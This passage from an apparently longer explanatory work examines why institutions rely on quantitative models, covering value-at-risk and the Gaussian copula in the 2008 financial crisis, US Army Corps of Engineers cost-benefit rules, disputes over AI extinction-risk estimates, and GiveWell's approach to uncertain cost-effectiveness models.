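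An analyst calculates value-at-risk by working out what the bank's holdings would have gained or lost on each day of a past period, often a year. Suppose these results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million. Only 1 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the value-at-risk is $23.3 million. Value-at-risk doesn't measure how much the bank will lose on days when its losses exceed $23.3 million.

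In *The Turner Review* (2009), Britain's Financial Services Authority listed four problems with the method, including its short observation period. If the bank's gains and losses swing three times as widely the next year, it will lose more than $23.3 million on about 55 of 250 days. Under the international rules of the time, regulators presumed that a model was faulty after ten such days.

Another problem was the assumption that market moves follow a normal distribution. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. Under that assumption, a daily loss of even eight standard deviations should happen less than once in the age of the universe. A longer record might not have helped, because the Financial Services Authority found that some of the crisis's price movements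 were also nearly impossible under models that used more data.

The calculation also ignores what other banks do. When the swings triple, a bank has to sell two thirds of its holdings to bring its value-at-risk back to $23 million. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further and the swings grow. In calm markets, the same limit lets every bank buy more. Markets were calm in spring 2007, so value-at-risk was low when banks had already built up the holdings that later ruined some of them.

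The regulator's last objection was that it may be impossible to infer the odds of future price changes from past ones, however good the statistics. *VaR Is From Mars, Capital Is From Venus*, published by the risk-model vendor MSCI, rejects some of the regulator's reasons for abandoning value-at-risk as a basis for capital rules but adds others.

### Five mortgages

The second model dealt with loans that default together. Suppose five investors share a pool of five equal mortgages, each of which has a 5 percent chance of defaulting and becoming worthless. The first investor loses her money if any mortgage defaults, the second if at least two do, and so on, so the fifth loses hers only if all five default. If the mortgages are independent, the chance of that is

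$$0.05^5 = 0.0000003125$$

or about 3 in 10 million. If they always default together, it is 5 percent, which is 160,000 times higher. As with the reactor's two pumps, everything depends on how much the failures have in common.

Analysts needed a way to describe cases between these extremes. A copula is a formula that joins the separate odds for several events into odds for all their combinations. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, applied copulas to the time until each borrower defaults. David Li, then at a risk-software firm, took each borrower's odds from market data such as bond prices and used the copula to link them. The Gaussian copula makes the link with bell curves. In its simplest form, which Oldrich Vasicek had worked out years earlier, each loan $i$ gets a score:

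$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i$$

$M$ stands for the state of the economy, which all the borrowers share, and $Z_i$ for the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a bell curve. A mortgage defaults if its score falls below −1.645, which happens 5 percent of the time. The correlation $\rho$ sets how much the economy matters, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (nothing else does). These are the resulting chances that each investor loses her money:

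| Investor | Loses if at least | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 defaults | 23% | 19% | 5% |
| Second | 2 default | 2.3% | 4.4% | 5% |
| Third | 3 default | 0.12% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Fourth | 4 default | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 520 | 5% |
| Fifth | 5 default | 3 in 10 million | 1 in 4,400 | 5% |

The pool loses 5 percent on average in every column. A higher correlation only moves losses from the first investor to the later ones. The safest share is therefore very sensitive to the correlation, and is more than 700 times riskier at 0.3 than under independence.

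### How BBB became triple-A

Banks pooled thousands of mortgages, cut each pool into slices and paid a rating agency to grade the slices by risk of loss. The top slices got the highest grade, triple-A. The slices near the bottom, often rated BBB, were hard to sell. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, describes how banks solved this by buying BBB slices from many pools, putting them into a new pool called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and slicing that. The agencies rated about 80 percent of the new slices triple-A because they assumed that if one BBB slice failed, the others would probably survive.

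The agencies had little evidence for this. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* that the agencies chose the correlations largely by judgment. When Standard & Poor's introduced new rating software in November 2001, it used a correlation of 0.3 both for two securities of the same kind, such as two backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit), and for two companies in the same industry.

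But losses on slices of large pools are more closely correlated than defaults on the mortgages inside them. One borrower's illness barely affects a pool of thousands, so the pool's losses depend almost entirely on what the borrowers share, such as the housing market. For a very large pool of the mortgages above, the simple copula with a correlation of 0.3 gives a 5 percent chance that more than about 19 percent will default. Suppose a CDO holds one slice from each of five such pools, and each slice fails when defaults in its pool pass that level. If all five pools depend on the same national housing market, the slices will fail together, and the chance of losing all five is 5 percent. An analyst who treated the slices as five separate assets with a correlation of 0.3 would calculate that chance as 1 in 4,400, which is more than 200 times too low.

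Real CDOs were almost as uniform. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found that mortgage and home-equity securities made up 70 percent of the assets of a typical CDO of this kind, and slices of other housing CDOs made up another 19 percent. About three quarters of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006, so the borrowers had bought or refinanced near the top of the market.

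The default rates were also bad inputs. The agencies estimated them from past records, but subprime securities dated only from the 1990s, when house prices had risen almost continuously. If each mortgage in the five-mortgage pool has a 25 percent chance of default instead of 5 percent, the fifth investor's risk rises from 3 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, even when the mortgages are independent.

*The Signal and the Noise* (Nate Silver, 2012) reports that Standard & Poor's had put the chance of a triple-A CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12 percent. About 28 percent defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. A downgrade is not a default, and that figure covers ordinary mortgage securities as well as CDOs. But lenders stopped trusting the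 triple-A grade. In April 2007 they typically lent $96 to $98 against a triple-A CDO slice worth $100. By August 2008 the figure was $5, and only in theory, because they no longer accepted such slices as collateral.

### Did anyone believe the models?

The journalist Felix Salmon (2009) made Li's formula famous with his Wired article *Recipe for Disaster: The Formula that Killed Wall Street*. He argues that the formula became so entrenched, and so profitable, that people ignored warnings about its limits. The Financial Services Authority similarly thought that complicated mathematics had falsely reassured bank directors, who then overlooked obvious signs of danger such as very fast growth in lending.

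The specialists who ran the models were not misled in this way. MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews, 29 of them with quants, the mathematicians who build banks' models. They had met eight of the quants before the crisis, and five of those eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four of the five were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. Their main complaint was that matching the market prices of all the slices of a pool required a different correlation for each slice, when a single pool should have a single correlation. One quant said the copula was an elaborate interpolation rather than a model.

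Bank staff kept using the copula because bonuses, accounting and risk control depended on it. For example, a trader who sold a ten-year deal for 100 when it was worth 95 wanted the bank to count the profit of 5 immediately, while it could still raise his bonus, rather than in ten yearly instalments, since he would probably have left by then. Accountants allowed this only if they could check the value and thought the profit was safe, and they judged both with the copula that every other bank used. Risk controllers used it to decide whether a trade was safe enough to make. Traders at different firms negotiated complicated deals by quoting the correlation instead of the price.

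One quant explained in November 2007 that a quant with a better model would gain nothing from it, because other banks would still use the copula to set prices. Trades that were correct under the better model would look wrong and might lose money for years. J.P. Morgan's quants had devised the standard version of the copula, but the bank waited a year to adopt it for its own valuations, and did so because everyone else had.

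Quants kept using the copula even when it visibly failed. In May 2005 Standard & Poor's downgraded the debt of General Motors and Ford. Several hedge funds lost heavily on trades in slices of company debt, and on some days no correlation entered into the model could reproduce market prices. The model failed in this way more often after 2007. Quants then changed its assumption that creditors always recover 40 percent of what a bankrupt company owes them.

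The quants distrusted the model's output, but that output still determined bonuses and trades, so the model was neither an oracle nor a thinking tool, the two usual descriptions. A model can therefore determine decisions even when the experts who run it think it is wrong, if accountants, managers and other firms all depend on its output.

These quants also did not cause the fatal losses. They mostly dealt in company debt, where a bank might lose a billion dollars and survive. Citigroup lost $34 billion on CDOs made from mortgage securities, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. Other departments usually handled those CDOs and relied on the rating agencies' ratings. MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed them which correlation model it had used, and found that it had used none. The agencies mostly used older, simpler models related to Li's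 formula, so MacKenzie and Spears think Salmon was wrong to focus on Li.

### Paid to find the errors

Others give more weight to incentives. According to the commission, the bankers, managers and agencies that produced CDOs all earned fees that rose with the amount sold, and the bankers' bonuses rose with the fees. The commission blamed "human action and inaction", not "computer models gone haywire". But it also concluded that banks and rating agencies had let models replace judgment too often.

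Incentives and faulty models made each other worse. Anyone could download the agencies' rating software and test a CDO before building it. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the securities with the highest returns that would still earn large triple-A slices. High returns usually mean that investors see a high risk, so these programs picked securities whose risk the software underestimated. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that people were looking for errors in their favour. A rating method that was slightly wrong on average could be badly wrong about the CDOs that people built to pass it.

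The ratings also changed the risk they were supposed to measure. CDO managers were soon buying virtually all of the BBB slices, which gave lenders a reason to make more subprime loans. Unlike calculating the odds of a reactor meltdown, publishing a formula that rates subprime debt as safe increases the risk, because it leads people to make more subprime loans on worse terms.

The biggest producers of CDOs kept many of the top slices, which incentives alone don't explain. The commission concluded that they believed their own models. Citigroup's chief executive told it that he wouldn't have found it remarkable for the bank to hold $40 billion of top-rated mortgage debt. Some of the people below him may have known better and been content to collect their bonuses before the losses came. But the bank would hardly have held such a position if its leaders had seen a 28 percent chance of default.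 The most plausible explanation is that the models contained a large error, and the bonuses rewarded people for exploiting it and gave nobody a reason to correct it.

### Would judgment have done better?

Bankers without models might not have avoided the crisis, because the models' worst inputs were themselves judgments. The agencies' experts chose the correlation of 0.3, and they judged that they could estimate defaults from a period of rising house prices. People who used no formula also underestimated the risk. In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund wrote that spreading credit risk among many investors had made the financial system more resilient. In the summer of 2007 the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary both said publicly that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained.

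Investors' collective judgment was no better. Before the crash, the price of insuring against a bank's default implied that risks were at a historic low, and bank share prices gave no warning either. The insurance prices ranked some banks correctly, with the British lender Northern Rock as riskier than others. Investors had also seen the ratings, so this is not a clean test of unaided judgment. However, the Financial Services Authority pointed out that the Japanese and Swedish banking crises and the failure of American savings banks in the 1980s had involved almost entirely traditional lending. It still thought that formulas assess ordinary mortgages better than bank officers do, and that ratings had ranked simpler debts reasonably well.

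The investors whom CDO managers displaced provide the best case for judgment. These traditional buyers of risky mortgage slices had examined the underlying loans with great care, but they withdrew when CDO managers, who relied on ratings, paid more. They may have been a rare case of experts who knew something important that the formula left out, though nobody measured how well they would have forecast the losses.

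A different model might have worked better than no model. Goldman Sachs estimated the default risks and correlations of mortgage CDOs from current market prices instead of past defaults, and it began to get out of subprime debt late in 2006. MacKenzie and Spears suspect that its method was part of the reason, but lawsuits prevented them from interviewing the people involved. A cruder explicit model with only one input, such as a rule to reduce risk whenever lending grows much faster than the economy, would also have given a warning.

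### Checking the models

American regulators responded by asking banks to manage model risk, the danger of losing money through decisions based on a model's output. They issued detailed guidance in 2011. On 17 April 2026, they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written jointly with two other agencies and meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under this guidance, a bank should keep a list of its models, state the purpose of each, and have experts test it, normally before its first use. The experts examine the model's assumptions and compare its output with what happens, and the bank should repeat the tests as conditions change.

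Several of the recommendations address failures from before 2008. Banks should examine models they buy from outsiders rather than rely on an agency's software without understanding it. They should look for assumptions that several models share, since one mistake could make them all fail at once. They should also subject models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the authority to get them corrected. The quants who disliked the copula had the expertise, but they could not change a standard that other banks and their own accountants relied on. Outside critics of an AI timelines model usually have expertise and independence, but they also lack the authority to make its builders change it.

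The new guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance applies only to complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, so simple arithmetic, such as the grant-maker's multiplication of three probabilities, would not count as a model. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI models before deciding on any further steps.

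## Why institutions trust numbers: US Army engineers and AI risk estimates

Bank accountants accepted the Gaussian copula because every other bank used it, which was little evidence that it was right. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that government officials adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders do not trust their judgment. If so, a method can also spread because it looks impartial, whether or not it is accurate.

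### Rules for people nobody trusts

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, compares statistical rules to a tax code. A government could let experts decide what each person ought to pay, and they might do better than the rules. But taxpayers would soon suspect the experts of favouritism, so the law spells out how to calculate every deduction.

American accountants lost much of their discretion in this way. In the 1920s and 1930s, their leaders argued that companies' published figures often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on accountants' professional judgment. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories, and they largely succeeded in imposing them. Porter concludes that a profession that has to calculate by rule is usually weak. Victorian actuaries in Britain had a stronger position. *In Numbers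 We Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how they fended off standard accounts for insurance firms, partly by arguing that too much openness would alarm the public.

### Is the dam worth building?

Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and waterways. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they rarely examined its figures closely. Then the Flood Control Act of 1936 required that a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they accrue", exceed its costs (quoted in Resources' *New Guidelines for Water*). Porter called the Act an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits" (quoted in the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning*, 2004).

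The Corps now had to show a ratio of benefits to costs above 1. If a dam costs $C$ to build and brings benefits worth $B$ a year for $n$ years, and the interest rate is $r$, the ratio is

$$\frac{B}{C} \times \frac{1-(1+r)^{-n}}{r}$$

Suppose a dam costs $30 million and prevents $1 million of flood damage a year. The result depends on two numbers that have nothing to do with the river:

| Assumed life | Interest at 2.5% | Interest at 4% |
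|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 50 years | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The dam passes in only one of the four cases. The Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency that built irrigation dams, used that case's assumptions for its Missouri basin plan and got a benefit-cost ratio of 1.1. If the costs came at the start and the benefits were spread evenly, an interest rate of 3 percent would have pushed the ratio below 1.

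The Corps's opponents soon learned to attack such assumptions. Electricity companies regarded public dams as creeping socialism, and complained that the Corps had overvalued the dams' power by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railway companies, which competed with canals, made the Corps explain how it had forecast freight traffic and chosen its interest rate. The companies rarely won, but the Corps found it much harder to defend its figures by appealing to professional judgment.

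The Corps's fights with other agencies did more damage. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. The Corps saw it as a flood control project. An official recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Resources People and Issues* that if the Bureau built it, local people would have to pay part of the cost, and reclamation law would limit how much land each owner could irrigate. Large and small farmers therefore took sides. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency was to depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring the greater benefit, but each agency measured benefits by its own method and got the answer that favoured itself. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. In 1972 the court in *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Company* concluded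 that Congress had settled it in favour of flood control, but remarked that officials had said so much that every party could find a quotation to support its position.

In 1946 the agencies set up a committee to agree on common methods and prevent more fights like this. It produced the nonbinding Green Book, formally the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950). In the same U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview, the official described the arguments over the drafts. The Corps counted the full value of crops that a dam would save from floods. But if a flood destroys a crop worth $100,000 that would have cost $30,000 to harvest, the farmer loses only $70,000. The Corps also wanted to count what visitors would spend on boating and fishing at a reservoir, although that money is a cost to the visitors. The official said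 that with the Corps's definitions "you could do almost anything you want".

The order of events supports Porter's thesis. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority early in the century, and the Corps had little need for standard methods. Pressure for uniform rules came around 1940, when powerful opponents began to dispute the numbers. But spending on water projects had also grown enormously in the 1930s, and a government might reasonably check large sums more carefully even if it trusted the people spending them.

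### The French engineers

Officials can calculate without binding themselves to rules, as French state engineers did in the nineteenth century. These engineers came from the École Polytechnique, which trained the country's highest officials. They put money values on the benefits of roads and canals, as the Corps did later, but they could decide for themselves how to use the results. *The engineer as judge* describes how their predecessors had already taken up calculus in the eighteenth century, so they did not lack mathematical skill. The Corps had less freedom for political reasons. According to The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, politicians and rival agencies could challenge American engineers' personal judgment more easily than they could in France or Britain.

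This is a difference of degree. *Book review trust in numbers* (2024), a review of Porter's book, points out that French engineers also came under strong political pressure when they helped decide which railways to fund. With that much money at stake, even these elite engineers could not simply expect to be trusted.

### What the rules are good for

Porter's explanation of why people adopted cost-benefit analysis doesn't show that the numbers were wrong, though his history can make the practice look like a charade. In an interview, *The Greatest Number* (Porter and Florin), he acknowledges that rules also have a benefit unrelated to accuracy. If welfare officials could hand out money according to their own sense of need, they might favour people close to them, and anyone they saw as different would suffer most. A rule gives those people something to appeal to. *A measured defense of quantification*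 similarly argues that strict scientific standards make it harder for officials to direct public money to their friends.

Discretion can also fail. *In Numbers We Trust* blames Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely on a complacent government that had not even created a database of infected herds.

The Corps's rules gave outsiders a way to object. A railway company could show that an engineer had overestimated a canal's freight, whereas it could not disprove his feeling that the canal was worthwhile. But outsiders needed money and expertise to check the estimates, and few people in the flood plain could have recalculated the Corps's ratios. A uniform rule can also lead every agency to make the same mistake.

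Whether the rules led to better dams is a separate question. The formulas that outperformed parole boards had been tested against what prisoners later did. Testing the Corps's ratios would require comparing the predicted benefits of many dams with the actual ones. John W. Morris, a former head of the Corps, said in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *John W. Morris* that its analyses always overestimated costs and underestimated benefits, but he also thought the ratio had become overused and misused. His claim about costs and benefits is hard to reconcile with definitions that could justify almost anything, and he had an obvious interest in making it.

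### Extinction as a percentage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk from AI carry authority they have not earned. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that most probabilities people encounter are grounded in something, such as an insurer's records, so people assume that a forecaster's 10 percent is too. The Reactor Safety Study's summary benefited from a similar assumption when it compared calculated reactor risks with plane crash risks based on counts of actual crashes.

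They argue that there are no similar past events, no trusted theory and no relevant forecasting record to base an estimate on. They accept that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids, although no human has seen a catastrophic impact. Astronomers can work out how often large impacts occur from records of thousands of small ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests.

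Past events are much less useful without the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal takes a set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the number of attacks falls steadily as deaths rise. Extending that line until it covers everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover only three powers of ten, and the line has to continue for another seven. A slight downward curve would make the answer a thousand times smaller. The slope also varied over the period, and changing it by 1 over seven powers of ten changes the answer ten-million-fold. AI forecasters have no comparable set of past events to extend.

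An experiment reported by titotal suggests that many people have no stable estimate. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. It then showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million. Because the second question both changed the format and added examples, we can't tell which mattered more. Specialists who have thought about the question for years may give steadier answers than these members of the public, and running the same experiment on them would cost little.

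Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. After a tournament publishes its median, later forecasters may start from that figure and adjust it slightly, so their estimates converge without new evidence. Porter noticed the same thing in official statistics, whose categories "become increasingly real" once they are official (quoted in Christianity Today, *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*, 1997).

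One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is weaker. They argue that common scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for putting a risk too low than too high, so an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of her range. Suppose she gives even odds to the risk being 1 percent or one in a million. Her best answer under such a rule is the average, about 0.5 percent. They suggest that something like the middle of her range would better express what she believes, which is 0.01 percent on a scale of powers of ten. But if she gives even odds to those two values, her probability is about 0.5 percent, and the scoring rule has not inflated it. Rasmussen's team made the mistake of choosing the middle of such a range for the reactor's control rods.

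The Corps had to state its interest rate and its freight forecast, and a railway company could dispute them. Someone who says only that the risk of extinction is 10 percent has followed no rule and stated no inputs. The number looks as impartial as a benefit-cost ratio, but it doesn't limit what that person can claim. With an explicit model of the risk, a critic can dispute each step, even if the inputs are guesses.

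### Would words be better?

Molly Hickman's reply begins with the alternative to numbers, which is describing likelihood in words. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "probably" and "little chance" meant, they gave widely different answers. Numbers also let people follow a change of opinion. Metaculus's combined forecast of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Meanwhile, one headline said that Russia probably wouldn't invade and another said that it would not. Anyone can also score numerical forecasts. The Brier score for the Metaculus forecast improved from 0.44 in December to 0.30 in late January and 0.09 on 11 February.

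This is a good argument for forecasting wars but a weak one for forecasting extinction, because the Ukraine question, unlike extinction, had precedents, new evidence every week and an answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of that kind, and they recommend forecasting AI's performance on realistic tasks and its effects on jobs.

Numbers can be misread as well. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousandth of that. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Still, if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have known how much risk she had in mind.

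Hickman's stronger point is that a government cannot avoid taking a view of the risk. Suppose a law restricting AI would cost $500 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and the government values avoiding extinction at $100 trillion. The law is worth passing only if the risk is above 5 percent:

| Estimate of the risk | Value of cutting it by a tenth | Pass the law? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | $38 billion | No |
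| 5% | $500 billion | Break-even |
| 12% (upper quartile of AI experts) | $1.2 trillion | Yes |

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. That is sound advice about such policies, but this law would not help if the risk is negligible. A government that rejects it because it has no reliable number acts as it would if it thought the risk was below 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is itself a forecast, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be.

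Their best answer is that the burden of justifying estimates falls on those who want to limit people's freedom, not on those who oppose the limits. The Flood Control Act similarly required the Corps to show that a dam was worthwhile. This is a defensible political principle, but it settles only who has to produce the evidence. It gives no reason to think the risk is small, and someone who believes that a mistake could kill everyone may reasonably want the burden to fall on the companies building AI.

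### New evidence since 2024

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread over decades. They still rejected extinction probabilities as a basis for policy and urged governments to build resilience to many kinds of shock. Their policy advice therefore depends less on any one estimate of extinction risk and more on a forecast of how fast AI will spread.

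They had also written in 2024 that anyone who insisted on using the 2022 tournament should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review weakened the case for that advice, because AI had won gold at the mathematics Olympiad earlier than either group had expected, and the superforecasters had expected it later than the experts had.

The review also found evidence against Hickman's suggestion to trust people less about AI's dangers if its progress keeps surprising them. People who did well on the tournament's short-term questions were about as worried about the long term as the others. Her suggestion is still reasonable for forecasts of AI progress.

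In their 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues took the middle position that forecasts should guide preparation but not dictate policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had already asked forecasters to publish their methods and evidence alongside their numbers, as the railway companies had demanded of the Corps.

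## GiveWell and the case against relying on one model

Publishing a calculation lets critics dispute its inputs, but a funder must still decide how much to trust the result. The charity evaluator GiveWell publishes detailed calculations but does not base its decisions on them alone. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defended this practice in several essays between 2011 and 2014, and some of the best replies were in the readers' comments.

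GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* includes a calculation for mosquito nets in Uganda. The nets protect a young child for two years. Without them, malaria would kill 0.6 percent of young children a year, and the nets prevent 51 percent of those deaths. Multiplying the three figures gives one death prevented for every 163 young children reached. GiveWell then adds other benefits, such as higher incomes in adulthood, and lowers the estimate because other funders might have paid for the nets anyway. It concludes that spending on the nets does 18 times as much good as giving the same money to poor households in cash. Some inputs to its models are moral judgments. GiveWell's *How uncertain is our cost-effectiveness analysis?* gives the example of how much to value better health compared with higher income.

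### Two ways to compare charities

In his 2014 essay for GiveWell, Karnofsky contrasted two ways of deciding. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, enters a best guess for each part and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person weighs the conclusions from several perspectives and caps the influence of the uncertain ones.

He imagined a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that funds basic research to make it likelier that people will one day settle in space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then reduces the estimates for every reason to doubt them. The discounts in this table are Karnofsky's, and the starting figures are invented:

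| | Vaccination | Space research |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1 life per $1,000 | 10 lives per $1 |
| Doubts about the calculation | ÷ 2 | ÷ 20 |
| Doubts about the organisation | ÷ 2 | ÷ 4 |
| Experts prefer vaccination | – | ÷ 5 |
| Similar charities' track record | – | ÷ 20 |
| Final estimate | 1 life per $4,000 | 1 life per $800 |

The discounts divide the space charity's estimate by 8,000 and the vaccination charity's by only 4. The space charity still ranks higher, as it always will if its starting estimate is more than 2,000 times larger. An estimate that large is easy to reach. This one comes from assuming that $1 million raises the chance of settling space by one in a billion, and that settling space is worth 10 quadrillion lives. If the sequence thinker had guessed 1 quadrillion, the vaccination charity would have ranked higher.

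A cluster thinker considers the same facts, including the expected values. She gives the space charity only a little credit for its higher estimate, because the calculation is so uncertain. The vaccination charity has a good estimate that is unlikely to be badly wrong. It also seems better run, experts prefer it, and similar charities have done well before. She chooses vaccination without deciding how likely people are to settle in space or how much that would be worth.

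The two people therefore differ in how much they let an uncertain calculation influence them. Karnofsky says such a calculation lacks robustness, which is roughly the chance that its conclusion would survive more information or a better model. Even a precise number can lack robustness. The less robust an argument is, the lower the cap on its weight, whatever it concludes. A very uncertain argument that helping animals is 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty counts for no more than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. When a calculation is robust enough, as many are in engineering, the cap makes no difference and both people reach the same decision.

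### Reasons for a cap

One bad number can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Karnofsky's example was the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson listed ten conditions for success and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 percent. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he valued each extra year of life at $100,000 for someone who earns $50,000 a year. That comes to $5 million for a long life if each year counts 2 percent less than the one before. He halved this because a person might only half identify with whoever wakes up, which made a 5 percent chance of revival worth $125,000.

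If one of the ten conditions had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 75 percent, the 5 percent chance would fall to about 1 in 1.5 million, and its value to less than $2. One reader accepted Hanson's ten conditions but gave them different probabilities, including 0.1 percent for one. Those probabilities multiply to about 1 in 7 million, although the reader described the result as roughly one in a billion.

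Karnofsky thinks such errors usually make an unconventional plan look too promising, because people overlook conditions it needs. But long chains of reasoning can also make a plan look less promising than it is, as Yudkowsky complained, so a standard discount would make some estimates worse.

Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasters combine several models, and the forecasting tournaments support him. But averaging predictions does not cap the extreme ones. Suppose a funder gives a 99 percent chance to a model in which a grant is worth 1 unit, and a 1 percent chance to another in which it is worth a million. The weighted average is about 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the model she hardly believes. Some forecasters discard outliers, which is closer to what Karnofsky recommends. The success of combined forecasts is a good reason to consult many models, but only weak support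 for the cap.

The better argument is that every model leaves things out. Karnofsky expects most effects of a donation to be ones nobody listed in advance. He thinks expert opinion often predicts which way the missing arguments would point, and that following ordinary moral rules often leads to good results nobody foresaw. He also imagines a drunk person who reasons that jumping from a height is an excellent idea. Any discount the person applied for being drunk would come from the same impaired judgment, so it would be safer to refuse anything strange and drastic, however good the calculation looks. Likewise, an amateur investor who finds an apparent bargain should assume that the market price is more accurate than their own estimate. A funder who has studied a subject for years has less reason to defer, so the right limit on a calculation's weight depends on the person as well as the calculation.

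### Where sequence thinking is better

Karnofsky nevertheless believed that the world needed more sequence thinking, even more than it needed more cluster thinking. He thought most people defer far too much to what seems normal. Following a chain of reasoning without checking it against expert opinion or convention can lead to an important idea that a cluster thinker would have dismissed at the start. He had at first resisted the arguments that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones and that letting more people move abroad for work would bring large gains, but he changed his mind when he saw how much research was behind them.

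A written chain of reasoning is also easier to discuss, whereas a cluster thinker may be unable to say which past experiences make her suspicious of a plan. Karnofsky thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness work had probably helped more by making its staff clarify and debate their views than by showing that some top charities were better than others. He also noticed that people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it more deeply, while cluster thinkers start with sensible opinions and improve less.

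He proposed exploring with sequence thinking and making the final choice with cluster thinking. He allowed one exception, for small bets on strange ideas when those bets would lead people to test and improve the ideas. He had started GiveWell in that spirit, expecting many of its original ideas to be wrong. In the terms used for models of AI, he treated a cost-effectiveness model mainly as a thinking tool but still gave its output some weight.

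### Shrinking a rough estimate

Karnofsky had already tried to put part of this argument into mathematics in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was answering people who ranked charities by rough calculations. For example, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can had started from an estimate that treating children for parasitic worms bought a year of healthy life for $3.40. He reasoned that even if a deworming charity wasted 26 percent of its money, the cost would be only $4.60, so donors could support it without looking into that part of its work.

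To show what was wrong with this, Karnofsky compared a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one's rating more. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same method would give the two restaurants these scores:

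$$\frac{3 \times 5 + 10 \times 3.66}{13} \approx 3.97 \qquad \frac{200 \times 4.75 + 10 \times 3.66}{210} \approx 4.70$$

The imaginary reviews act as a prior, meaning what someone believes before seeing the new evidence. Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error in an estimate instead. Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula for him. Suppose a donor's prior is a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and a calculation gives the value $x$ with an error of standard deviation $e$. The adjusted estimate is

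$$\frac{m/s^2 + x/e^2}{1/s^2 + 1/e^2}$$

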